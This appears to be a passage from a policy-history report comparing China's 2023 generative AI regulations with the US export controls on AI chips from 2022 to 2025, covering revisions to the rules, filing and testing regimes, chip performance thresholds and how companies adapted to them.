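The CAC issued the draft alone and took comments until 10 May. Under the draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the *provider*, the organisation that offers a generative AI service, would be responsible as the producer of everything the model generated. This also applied to a company that only sold other firms access to its model.

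Generated content had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be true and accurate. The provider had to guarantee that its training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, and did not infringe intellectual property. If the model produced forbidden content, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, use retraining or similar methods to prevent the model from producing it again.

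No developer of a large language model could have fully met these duties. These models are trained on text from millions of websites, much of it wrong or contradictory, and nobody can check it all. They also sometimes make up facts, because they are trained to predict likely text and have no separate store of true statements. If a model makes up a court case, the developer can retrain it so that the same question no longer produces that case, but a differently worded question may still produce it or another invented case.

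The draft would have made sense for a publisher, which chooses each statement and can correct it. The CAC had insisted for years that apps like Toutiao needed an editor, and it seems to have thought about chatbots the same way.

### What changed by July

The table compares the draft with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

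| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public in mainland China | Only services to the public in mainland China; research and in-house use exempt |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to increase them |
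| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar methods | Stop it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar methods, and report to the authorities; no three-month deadline |
| Real-name checks | Provider must require users' real identities | Clause deleted |
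| Assessment and filing | Before any service to the public | For services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people; the word "before" deleted |
| Overreliance and addiction | Provider must protect all users | Provider must protect minors |
| Penalties | Those in existing laws; where these are silent, warnings, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of service | Those in existing laws; where these are silent, warnings, orders to correct, and suspension of service |
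| Promotion of AI | One article of general support | Three articles, on balancing development with security, on use across industry, and on shared data and computing |

The narrower scope was probably the largest concession. The Interim Measures cover a company that puts a text model behind a public chat page, but not a Chinese employer that uses the same model in-house to rank job applications. The EU's 2021 proposal had nearly the opposite priorities. It treated the hiring tool as high-risk, but would mainly have required the operator of a general chat page to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

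Some changes were smaller than they look. The Interim Measures dropped the draft's identity clause, but the deep synthesis provisions still applied to chatbots, and Article 9 of those provisions still required identity checks. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, nevertheless concluded from the deletion that people could now technically use these services anonymously. The Interim Measures also dropped the draft's fine, but providers still faced the penalties in China's data and cybersecurity laws, some of which are far higher. The Library of Congress' *China*, a legal summary, puts the draft's maximum fine at about $13,920, a small sum for a company of Baidu's size.

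The promotion clauses also had a precedent in the draft, whose Article 3 offered state support for AI algorithms and frameworks. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) nonetheless presents three "pro-business" articles as additions. The final text did go further than the draft, promising public platforms for training data, more efficient sharing of computing power, and "tolerant and cautious" supervision that would vary with the type of service.

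The Interim Measures were stricter than the draft in a few places. Users now had to obey the content rules along with providers. Providers had to report illegal content to the authorities, and Article 20 let the CAC ask other agencies to block foreign services that broke Chinese law. Sun and Zeng connect Article 20 to people in China who used ChatGPT through accounts bought on the black market because OpenAI did not accept registrations from the country.

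### Who changed the draft

The CAC issued the final text with six other agencies: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; the ministries of education, science, industry and public security; and the broadcasting regulator. Sun and Zeng read this as a sign that the CAC had become less prominent.

The number of signatures is weak evidence for that, because the CAC had also issued the drafts of its two earlier rules alone, and other agencies had joined it on the final versions. Sheehan describes this as the CAC's normal method, which gives other agencies a stake in a rule and helps with enforcement. The identity of the new signatories is more informative, because neither the NDRC nor the science ministry had signed the earlier rules, and the NDRC was now listed second. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the order of signatures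 on a major Chinese regulation partly reflects each agency's influence.

Companies and scholars had also objected to the draft. Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk among those whose feedback seems to have mattered, along with research institutes tied to government bodies such as the industry ministry. Baidu had the most urgent interest. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March and lobbied quietly for changes. Legal scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments.

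No published record shows which comment led to which change, so the evidence for their influence is mainly that the final text resembles what they asked for. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, an earlier article by Sun and Zeng, relied on public statements to infer what firms and lawyers would tell the CAC. Still, the resemblance is close, and the timing is consistent with their influence. The CAC approved a revised text on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period ended. The agencies dated it 10 July and published it on 13 July, the day after Premier Li Qiang met the heads of leading internet companies to encourage them.

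Through these consultations, model developers told the regulator what training could and couldn't guarantee, and the regulator relaxed the duty to ensure truth to a duty to take measures towards it. The companies that supplied this information also wanted lighter rules, but they were right about the technology on this point, and independent scholars made similar criticisms.

### The belief that China was ahead

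Most accounts also attribute the softer text to China's position in AI. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders tighten control of technology when they feel strong and relax it when they feel behind. Between 2020 and 2022 they had reasons to feel strong. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, China published more AI research than any other country, and Alibaba and Baidu had designed their own AI chips. Many in the party believed China had largely caught up with the United States, so strict rules seemed to have few downsides.

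ChatGPT contradicted that belief. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, five years after the government had launched a national plan for AI. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood by titling her analysis with a party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

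If this reading is right, the CAC and its partners revised their beliefs about what a language model can be made to do and about how far Chinese firms trailed American ones. The second belief was unwritten, since no article of the earlier rules mentioned China's lead.

The dates complicate this explanation. ChatGPT had exposed the gap by December 2022 and GPT-4 widened it in March 2023, yet the CAC proposed its strictest text in April. No AI release of similar importance came between the draft and the final version, and the main change in that period was in who took part in the discussion. The CAC's job is to control content, so it would not necessarily soften a rule because Baidu was behind OpenAI. The NDRC and the companies cared a great deal about that. Officials across the government may have known for months that China was behind, and this may have affected the rule only when economic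 officials and companies joined the discussion.

The economy is another possible cause. According to the Carnegie Endowment, growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government might have eased rules on a promising industry for that reason even if Chinese chatbots had been the best in the world. The two causes are hard to separate, because a weak economy also made falling behind more damaging. But in his 2023 paper, published three days before the final text, Sheehan had already written that both China's global standing in AI and its growth prospects were shaping the response to ChatGPT.

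### The argument that political control stayed intact

A less generous reading is that the CAC gave up only what it could never have enforced. The April draft's demand for truth was impossible to meet, and the final text replaced it with "effective measures". The list of banned political content in Article 4 hardly changed. Both versions forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, and the final one also forbids content that harms the nation's image. Jia and Wang welcomed the new text as much more supportive than expected, but also noted that many political requirements remained.

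The behaviour of the resulting models supports this reading. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group critical of the Chinese government, says these controls can remain in exported models when foreign developers adapt them for local use but leave the "political security" settings in place. It cites a study of a DeepSeek model which found that some firms tried to remove bias in the party's favour, not always successfully, and others did not try.

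This argument is convincing about political content but goes too far if it treats the whole revision as cosmetic. The exemption for research and business use removed much of the industry from the rule's scope, and the narrower filing duty spared services with no influence on public opinion. In Leveson's terms, the government kept its goal and changed its model of the process. The April draft would have damaged Chinese firms without giving the party much more control over what chatbots wrote, so officials could drop its worst clauses without giving up anything they valued.

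The draft had also banned content that might upset the economic or social order, a phrase vague enough to cover almost anything. The final version mostly confines the ban to content that other laws and regulations already prohibit, but its examples include undermining "social stability", which is nearly as vague.

### From filing to public launch

Article 17 requires a company that offers a generative AI service to the public to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A public chatbot on general subjects almost certainly fits that description. The assessment follows a procedure that the CAC introduced in 2018 for forums, chat groups and similar services.

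The company submits its documents through the local office of the CAC. After completing the filing, it receives a number and appears on a public list. A second company whose product sends users' questions to the filed model over the internet goes through a simpler local *registration*. Digital Policy Alert notes that products already on sale must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

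Jia and Wang noted in July 2023 that the final text no longer told providers to complete these steps before serving the public. In practice, filing has worked much like a licence, whereas the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms let a company launch first and file within ten working days. Baidu restricted access to Ernie Bot until the end of August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, and then opened it to everyone. Sun and Zeng cite a report that by 4 September eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to offer services to the public.

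The Interim Measures don't specify how safe a model has to be to pass. TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, set the requirements in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which it published on 29 February 2024 after a draft the previous autumn. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with violations of core socialist values and discrimination. A company has to write its own banks of test questions, draw random samples from them and reach fixed pass marks.

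| What the company tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

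The bank of questions that a model should not refuse prevents developers from satisfying the censors with a chatbot that declines anything that mentions politics. The questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300. The company must therefore train the model to give an acceptable account of the political system, which takes more work than blocking the topic.

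The quotas also moved officials far from the April draft, which treated each forbidden answer as a violation to be eliminated. The committee accepted that a language model will fail some of the time, so under the standard a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. This approach fit the technology better and made political control easier to apply, since companies now had a target they could reach. The Carnegie Endowment considers the technical standards highly burdensome but clearer for developers than what came before.

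Companies write the test questions and grade the answers themselves, so they can make the test easier. The CAC partly offsets this by testing models itself. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models, including many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. This gave the CAC feedback that didn't depend entirely on developers' accounts, whereas the US reporting system of 2023 relied on developers' own tests.

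The CAC's system mostly tests for the risks that worry the party. The standard has quotas for political content, discrimination, commercial offences and violations of personal rights. It sets no pass mark for whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the dangers that the American order of October 2023 singled out. The rules also exempt work that never reaches the public, so a company could train a very capable model and use it only in-house without filing it, even if the model could endanger people outside the company.

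### From interim rules to a general law

The word "interim" suggested that more permanent rules would follow. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced plans for a general AI law, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* reported that a first draft was expected in late 2024. Sheehan thought the separate rules were building towards such a law, which would tie them together as the EU's AI Act does.

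The government then delayed the AI law and kept adding to its existing rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In 2025 the State Council left the law out of its yearly list of planned legislation. The legislature added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. China does not appear to have adopted a general AI law since then, and the Interim Measures remain the main rule for chatbots.

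The first large addition was a labelling requirement that took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put hidden information in the files of AI-generated content and add a visible label where the content could mislead people. Social media platforms must look for the hidden mark and warn users when they find signs that content is synthetic. This extended the labelling duty in the 2022 deep synthesis provisions to the platforms that spread the content. Under a Beijing notice carried by Webull (2025), services that had already launched had to add the labels.

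The CAC then turned to chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, reported in late 2025 that the agency was planning measures on "anthropomorphic" services. The draft it published that December would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. Shortly before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents.

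The April 2023 draft required providers to protect all users from excessive reliance on generated content. In July the agencies narrowed this to minors, and three years later the CAC was again writing rules about adults who grow attached to a chatbot. The clause was a minor part of industry's objections to the draft, but it dealt with a real risk. Sheehan calls this approach *iterative* because officials issue another rule when they consider one flawed or too narrow. Companies then have to work out how several overlapping rules apply to the same product, a drawback that he says Chinese regulators accept.

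The number of approved services has grown quickly. By 31 March 2025, companies had filed 346 generative AI services, including Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 filed that year. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 filings and 481 registrations by the end of February 2026, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* adds 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 and 530.

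These figures make it hard to argue that the filing system has stopped Chinese companies from releasing chatbots. They are less useful for judging how strict the system is, because the CAC publishes only the services that pass, not those it rejects or sends back for more training.

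## US chip export controls from October 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, tightened the restrictions in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. The bureau focused on chips because developers train large AI models on thousands of them, few companies can make them, and physical goods are easier to track than algorithms.

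### The largest possible lead

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Export controls had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead and let rivals buy better chips as its own improved. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited the strategic environment.

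Sullivan set a goal for chips and did not predict how far ahead American AI would be. The lead assumption goes further than his speech, because it treats an advantage in chips as a large and predictable advantage in AI. It depends on three premises:

- Developers need the best chips, in large numbers, to build the best AI.
- China can neither make such chips nor get them from abroad.
- Chips elsewhere keep improving, so the gap in AI widens.

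Each premise can be false while the others are true. For instance, Chinese developers might find ways to train a good model with less computing power, even if no chips were smuggled into China.

Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that controls work. He said sanctions imposed earlier in 2022 had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that controls could be a "new strategic asset". This was weak evidence that controls would work against China, which had its own large chip industry, far more money and many more trading partners willing to resell to it.

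### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the restrictions mainly on military grounds. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In these reasons, the bureau described AI as a way to process data for armies and police, and did not mention chatbots or language models.

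The rule placed separate restrictions on buying chips and making them. The bureau tried to stop China from making its own by restricting exports of manufacturing equipment and requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips. It also used *foreign direct product rules*, which extend US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's best chips, depends on such technology, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the rule by ordering from it.

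A chip needed a licence if it met both parts of a test:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and leaving out ordinary memory.
- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The multiplication by bits makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, by the company's specifications. Both give 4,992:

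312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s, so it only just met both parts. The drafters probably set the limits with this chip in mind. Nvidia had told investors in August that the government already required a licence for the A100 and its successor, the H100. The bureau would generally apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for China.

The transfer rate mattered because developers train a large model on many chips at once, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend more time waiting. The drafters presumably wanted to restrict chips that work well in large groups while sparing those that are powerful only on their own, such as gaming cards. But a chip that fell short on either measure could still be exported, however high it scored on the other.

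### The A800 and H800

In early November 2022, about a month after the controls were introduced, Reuters reported that Nvidia was offering the Chinese market the A800, which had the A100's computing power but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 GB/s. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, which also exchanged data at 400 GB/s. The H800 was much slower than the H100 at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use in simulations, but just as fast in the shorter number formats that developers use for AI.

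The table applies the 2022 and 2023 tests to five Nvidia chips. The H100 figures are for its fastest version, and the H20 figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published them in November 2023.

| Chip | Processing score | Chip-to-chip transfer | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Free to sell | Licence needed |
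| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Free to sell | Free to sell |

The slower links lengthen training by proportionally less than they lengthen data transfers. Suppose a group of H100s spends 10% of its time waiting for data and the rest calculating. With H800s, the waiting takes 2.25 times as long (900 ÷ 400), so the whole job takes 12.5% longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by having chips calculate while data are in transit. The Chinese company Tencent estimated in April 2023 that H800s would cut the training time of its largest AI system from 11 days to four, according to Reuters.

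For about a year, therefore, Chinese companies could legally buy chips with over three times the processing score that was supposed to trigger a licence requirement. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including around 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. DeepSeek later trained its models on H800s.

In Leveson's terms, the bureau's process model covered chips well but left out how Nvidia would respond. Nvidia had a strong financial reason to design a product just below any published limit. Alternatively, officials may have expected something like the A800 and accepted it so that Nvidia could keep its Chinese revenue. In 2023 the bureau described its original approach as "calibrated" and said that it had tried not to interfere unduly with trade. If officials did expect such a chip, they soon decided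 that preserving the revenue was not worth allowing it.

### How the 2023 rule measured chips

The revision came out on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that officials had learned of chips that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It cites press and other public reporting, public comments and the intelligence community as the sources of this information.

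The new rule removed the transfer rate from the test, so Nvidia could no longer free a powerful chip by slowing its links. In its place the bureau used two measures. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is a tidier version of the old score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These computations make up most of a language model's arithmetic. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The A100's advertised 312 trillion operations per second correspond to 156 MacTOPS, and 2 × 156 × 16 again gives 4,992.

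Officials specified how to calculate TPP so that companies couldn't choose convenient numbers. If a chip works in several number formats, the highest TPP counts. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. The rule ignores the doubled speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

The other measure, *performance density*, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors:

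Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The bureau added the density measure because a buyer could otherwise replace one large restricted chip with several small ones. Suppose a manufacturer sold a chip with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres. Three of them would have a combined TPP of 5,100, more than an A100, though each would be far below the 4,800 threshold. Each chip's density would be 6.8, which would put it in the strictest class. The law firm Baker McKenzie also describes the change as a response to buyers getting around the rules with larger numbers of smaller chips.

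A data-centre chip fell into a controlled class if it met either condition in that class's row.

| Class | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful chips | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to under 5.92 |

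Sellers of the less powerful class of chips could notify the bureau of a planned sale to China and wait up to 25 days for an answer, instead of applying for a full licence. The bureau thought a buyer with enough money could still use these chips to train large AI systems.

Gaming chips were exempt if their TPP was under 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, was slightly above that level, and the company soon released a slower RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers.

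### Why the H20 was legal

Nvidia also designed new data-centre chips to fit the revised rule, and SemiAnalysis described them less than a month after the rule came out. The most important was the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. If its area is the same as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

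The H20 thus fell just short of both conditions for the less powerful class, and far short of the strictest one. Unlike the A800, it had reduced computing power, only about 15% of the H100's. The 2023 rule was therefore much more effective than its predecessor at limiting computing power. Training a large model would take several times as many H20s as H100s, along with the buildings and electricity to run them.

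Nvidia kept the H20's data transfer speeds high because the rule did not limit them. The chip exchanges data with other chips at 900 GB/s and reads its own memory at 4 TB/s, faster than the original H100's 3.35 TB/s. This makes it well suited to *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users.

A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to generate each new piece of text. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H20 can read about 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 can therefore generate text slightly faster for a single user, a task that leaves most of either chip's computing power idle. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the weights once for the whole group and computing power matters more, so the H100, which has more of it, regains much of its advantage.

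The bureau had written the rule to restrict chips for training AI. That was a reasonable priority in October 2023, but inference mattered more once developers began building reasoning models, which produce long stretches of text before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024. This part of the bureau's process model may have been adequate at first and later become outdated.

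Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, she would "control it the very next day." Yet Nvidia could still legally sell its H20 chip to China in January 2025. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell over a million H20s there in 2024, for about $12 billion.

### Subsidiaries, smugglers and rented computers

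The bureau had also learned that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips or run them in data centres abroad. The 2023 rule therefore extended the licence requirement to countries that the United States already considered risky because of national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. It also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. The bureau would usually approve licences for most of the added countries, so it mainly gained information about who was buying.

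These changes depended on honest paperwork, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had legal authority but little independent data on where chips went, and relied heavily on sellers to know their customers. The Center for a New American Security warned in 2023 that the bureau had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In August 2024 The New York Times described markets in Shenzhen where traders openly offered banned Nvidia chips. One businessman showed its reporters messages about a $103 million delivery of servers with more than 2,000 advanced chips from Hong Kong to mainland China.

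Renting chips was mostly legal. A Chinese developer could use an American company's computers over the internet without importing anything. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that such services could bypass the controls. The bureau replied that it shared the concern and asked the public for ideas. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the rule on cloud companies' foreign customers that Biden's executive order had called for, but it had not finished it a year later.

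After the 2022 rule came out, a commenter suggested that the bureau delay when future rules took effect so that companies could study them first. The bureau answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. The 2022 rule nevertheless gave Chinese buyers a year to stockpile A800s and H800s.

News about AI models seems to have influenced the 2023 rule as well. The bureau now mentioned "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" and frontier models that could help with cyberattacks and battlefield decisions. Nearly the same term appeared two weeks later in Biden's executive order. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the first rule, so officials probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted to stop. But the reasons they gave for changing the chip test itself were about chips and buyers.

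### Memory chips and foundries

By 2024 the bureau was paying more attention to chips that China designed itself. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei had released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Raimondo, who was visiting China at the time, later told Congress she had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". The phone showed that China could still make fairly advanced chips despite the controls, but not how many it could make or at what cost.

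AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor has to wait for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of it. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM because they expected restrictions.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024. It defined *memory bandwidth density* as the rate at which a memory stack transfers data, in GB/s, divided by the stack's area in square millimetres, and required an export licence for stacks with a density above 2. An HBM3 stack transfers up to 819 GB/s and takes up roughly 110 to 120 square millimetres, so its density is about 7. The bureau noted that all HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

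The control applied to HBM sold separately, so that Huawei could not fit it to its own processors. It did not apply to memory packaged with a processor such as the H20, so Chinese companies could still buy HBM legally as part of an Nvidia product. The December package also covered 24 types of manufacturing equipment and added 140 organisations to the *Entity List*, which names foreign buyers to whom even many ordinary goods cannot be sold without a licence.

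In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. TSMC had received an order for a matching design from Sophgo, another Chinese company, and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The case revealed a gap in the rules. A *foundry* such as TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, so it sees the design and knows which customer submitted it, but may not know who will use the finished chip.

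The bureau responded on 15 January 2025 with a due-diligence rule for foundries. Until then, a foundry could accept a customer's statement that a chip's performance was below the limits. Under the new rule, it had to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI processor unless good evidence showed otherwise. A designer that the US government trusted could vouch for its own chips. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company had to confirm that the finished product contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with about 54 billion in the A100.

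The transistor limit was useful because a manufacturer can check it without relying on the customer's performance claims. Foundries also had to send the bureau reports on some of their less established customers. The bureau made this revision in response to an outside laboratory's examination of a physical chip, within about three months. It had taken about a year to respond to the A800, which Nvidia advertised openly.

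### The AI Diffusion Framework

Two days before the foundry rule, and a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its most ambitious control, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It added restrictions on chips and model weights, and exceptions meant to make approved exports easier. Previous rules had covered China and countries through which chips might reach it. The framework required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).

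How easily a buyer could get a licence or exception depended largely on its country. Commentators described three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan, France, Germany and Taiwan | Practically unrestricted for companies based there |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates | Limited amounts, with more for approved companies |
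| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Presumption of refusal |

The bureau set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), so that they would not depend on any one product. Each middle-group country could import chips totalling 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s) did not count towards the limit. The White House expected this exception to cover most orders, especially from universities and hospitals.

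Companies could get more chips by becoming *validated end users*, which meant meeting security standards and reporting to the bureau. A cloud company with this status from the United States or an allied country could build data centres in much of the world without separate licences. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7% in any single middle-group country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in the middle group could apply for an allowance that grew to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

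These conditions addressed smuggling by limiting how many chips could go to any place from which they might be diverted. They also addressed a newer fear among officials that very large data centres planned by governments in the Persian Gulf might put the most powerful AI systems in countries with weaker security or close ties to China.

The bureau also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. Someone who steals or buys a model's weights gets the result of months of training without needing the chips that produced it. According to *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by Akin Gump, another law firm, the control covered only the most advanced *closed-weight* models and exempted those whose weights anyone could download. A training compute threshold determined which closed-weight models were covered.

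Controlling weights made sense as long as the best models were American and private. Exempting open weights was practical, because an export licence can't recall a file that people have already copied. But it meant that if a foreign developer published a comparable model, a company abroad could use it without a licence from the bureau. The control's value therefore depended on what developers outside the United States released, and DeepSeek published R1's weights seven days after the framework came out.

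Nvidia had already called the framework "unprecedented and misguided" and predicted that it would push customers to other suppliers. The framework put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group, and the European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on them. Sullivan had called in 2022 for closer cooperation with allies on technology, but the framework treated the allies Poland and Portugal as places from which chips might be diverted.

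The framework was also hard to reconcile with legal H20 sales to China. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese customers would buy about a million H20s in one year, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. That was roughly three times the computing power allotted to a middle-group country for three years. The comparison is a little unfair, because H20s did not count towards anyone's limit and middle-group countries such as Poland could also buy them freely. It still suggests that the bureau controlled China's access to chips through other countries more tightly than direct sales to China.

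The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the AI diffusion framework. Just before that deadline, the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### The evidence before DeepSeek-R1

Defenders of the controls could point to China's difficulty in making chips. Reuters reported in November 2024 that only about 20% of the newest AI processors SMIC made for Huawei were usable, while a manufacturer normally needs 70% or more to make money. SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and come only from the Dutch company ASML. It had to use older machines and repeat some steps, which raised costs and produced more faulty chips.

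The most useful testimony came from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who told a Chinese publication in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. His remark supports the premise that good chips matter, and suggests that Chinese companies could not smuggle as many as they wanted.

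Critics argued that the controls were speeding up the growth of China's chip industry, which they were supposed to slow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in May 2023 that if China couldn't buy chips from the United States, it would build them itself. Some commenters on the 2022 rule had also warned the bureau that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. The companies making these arguments wanted to keep their customers, but the arguments are plausible, because Huawei had few large domestic buyers for its AI chips while Nvidia's were available and many more once Nvidia's were restricted.

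The Chinese government had been spending heavily to replace foreign chips for years before the controls and would probably have continued without them, which weakens the argument that the controls spurred China's chip industry. The controls did add demand for Chinese chips from private companies, but the restrictions on equipment made that demand harder to meet. By January 2025, shortages at SMIC were better documented than any breakthrough that the controls had caused.

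Critics had stronger evidence about the models themselves. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank whose conference hosted Sullivan's 2022 speech. In May 2024 Schmidt put the American lead in AI at two or three years. That December he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. This was one well-informed person's impression, but Schmidt had strongly supported competing with China on technology. Raimondo, whose department wrote the rules, told The Wall Street Journal the same month that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", and that investing in American industry mattered more.

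Chinese companies had fewer and worse chips than they wanted, but their models were still improving quickly. This evidence supported fairly well the premise that developers need large numbers of good chips, but not the belief that a shortage would produce a wide and predictable gap in AI. The size of the gap also depended on how efficiently each side used its chips, which no US export rule measured.

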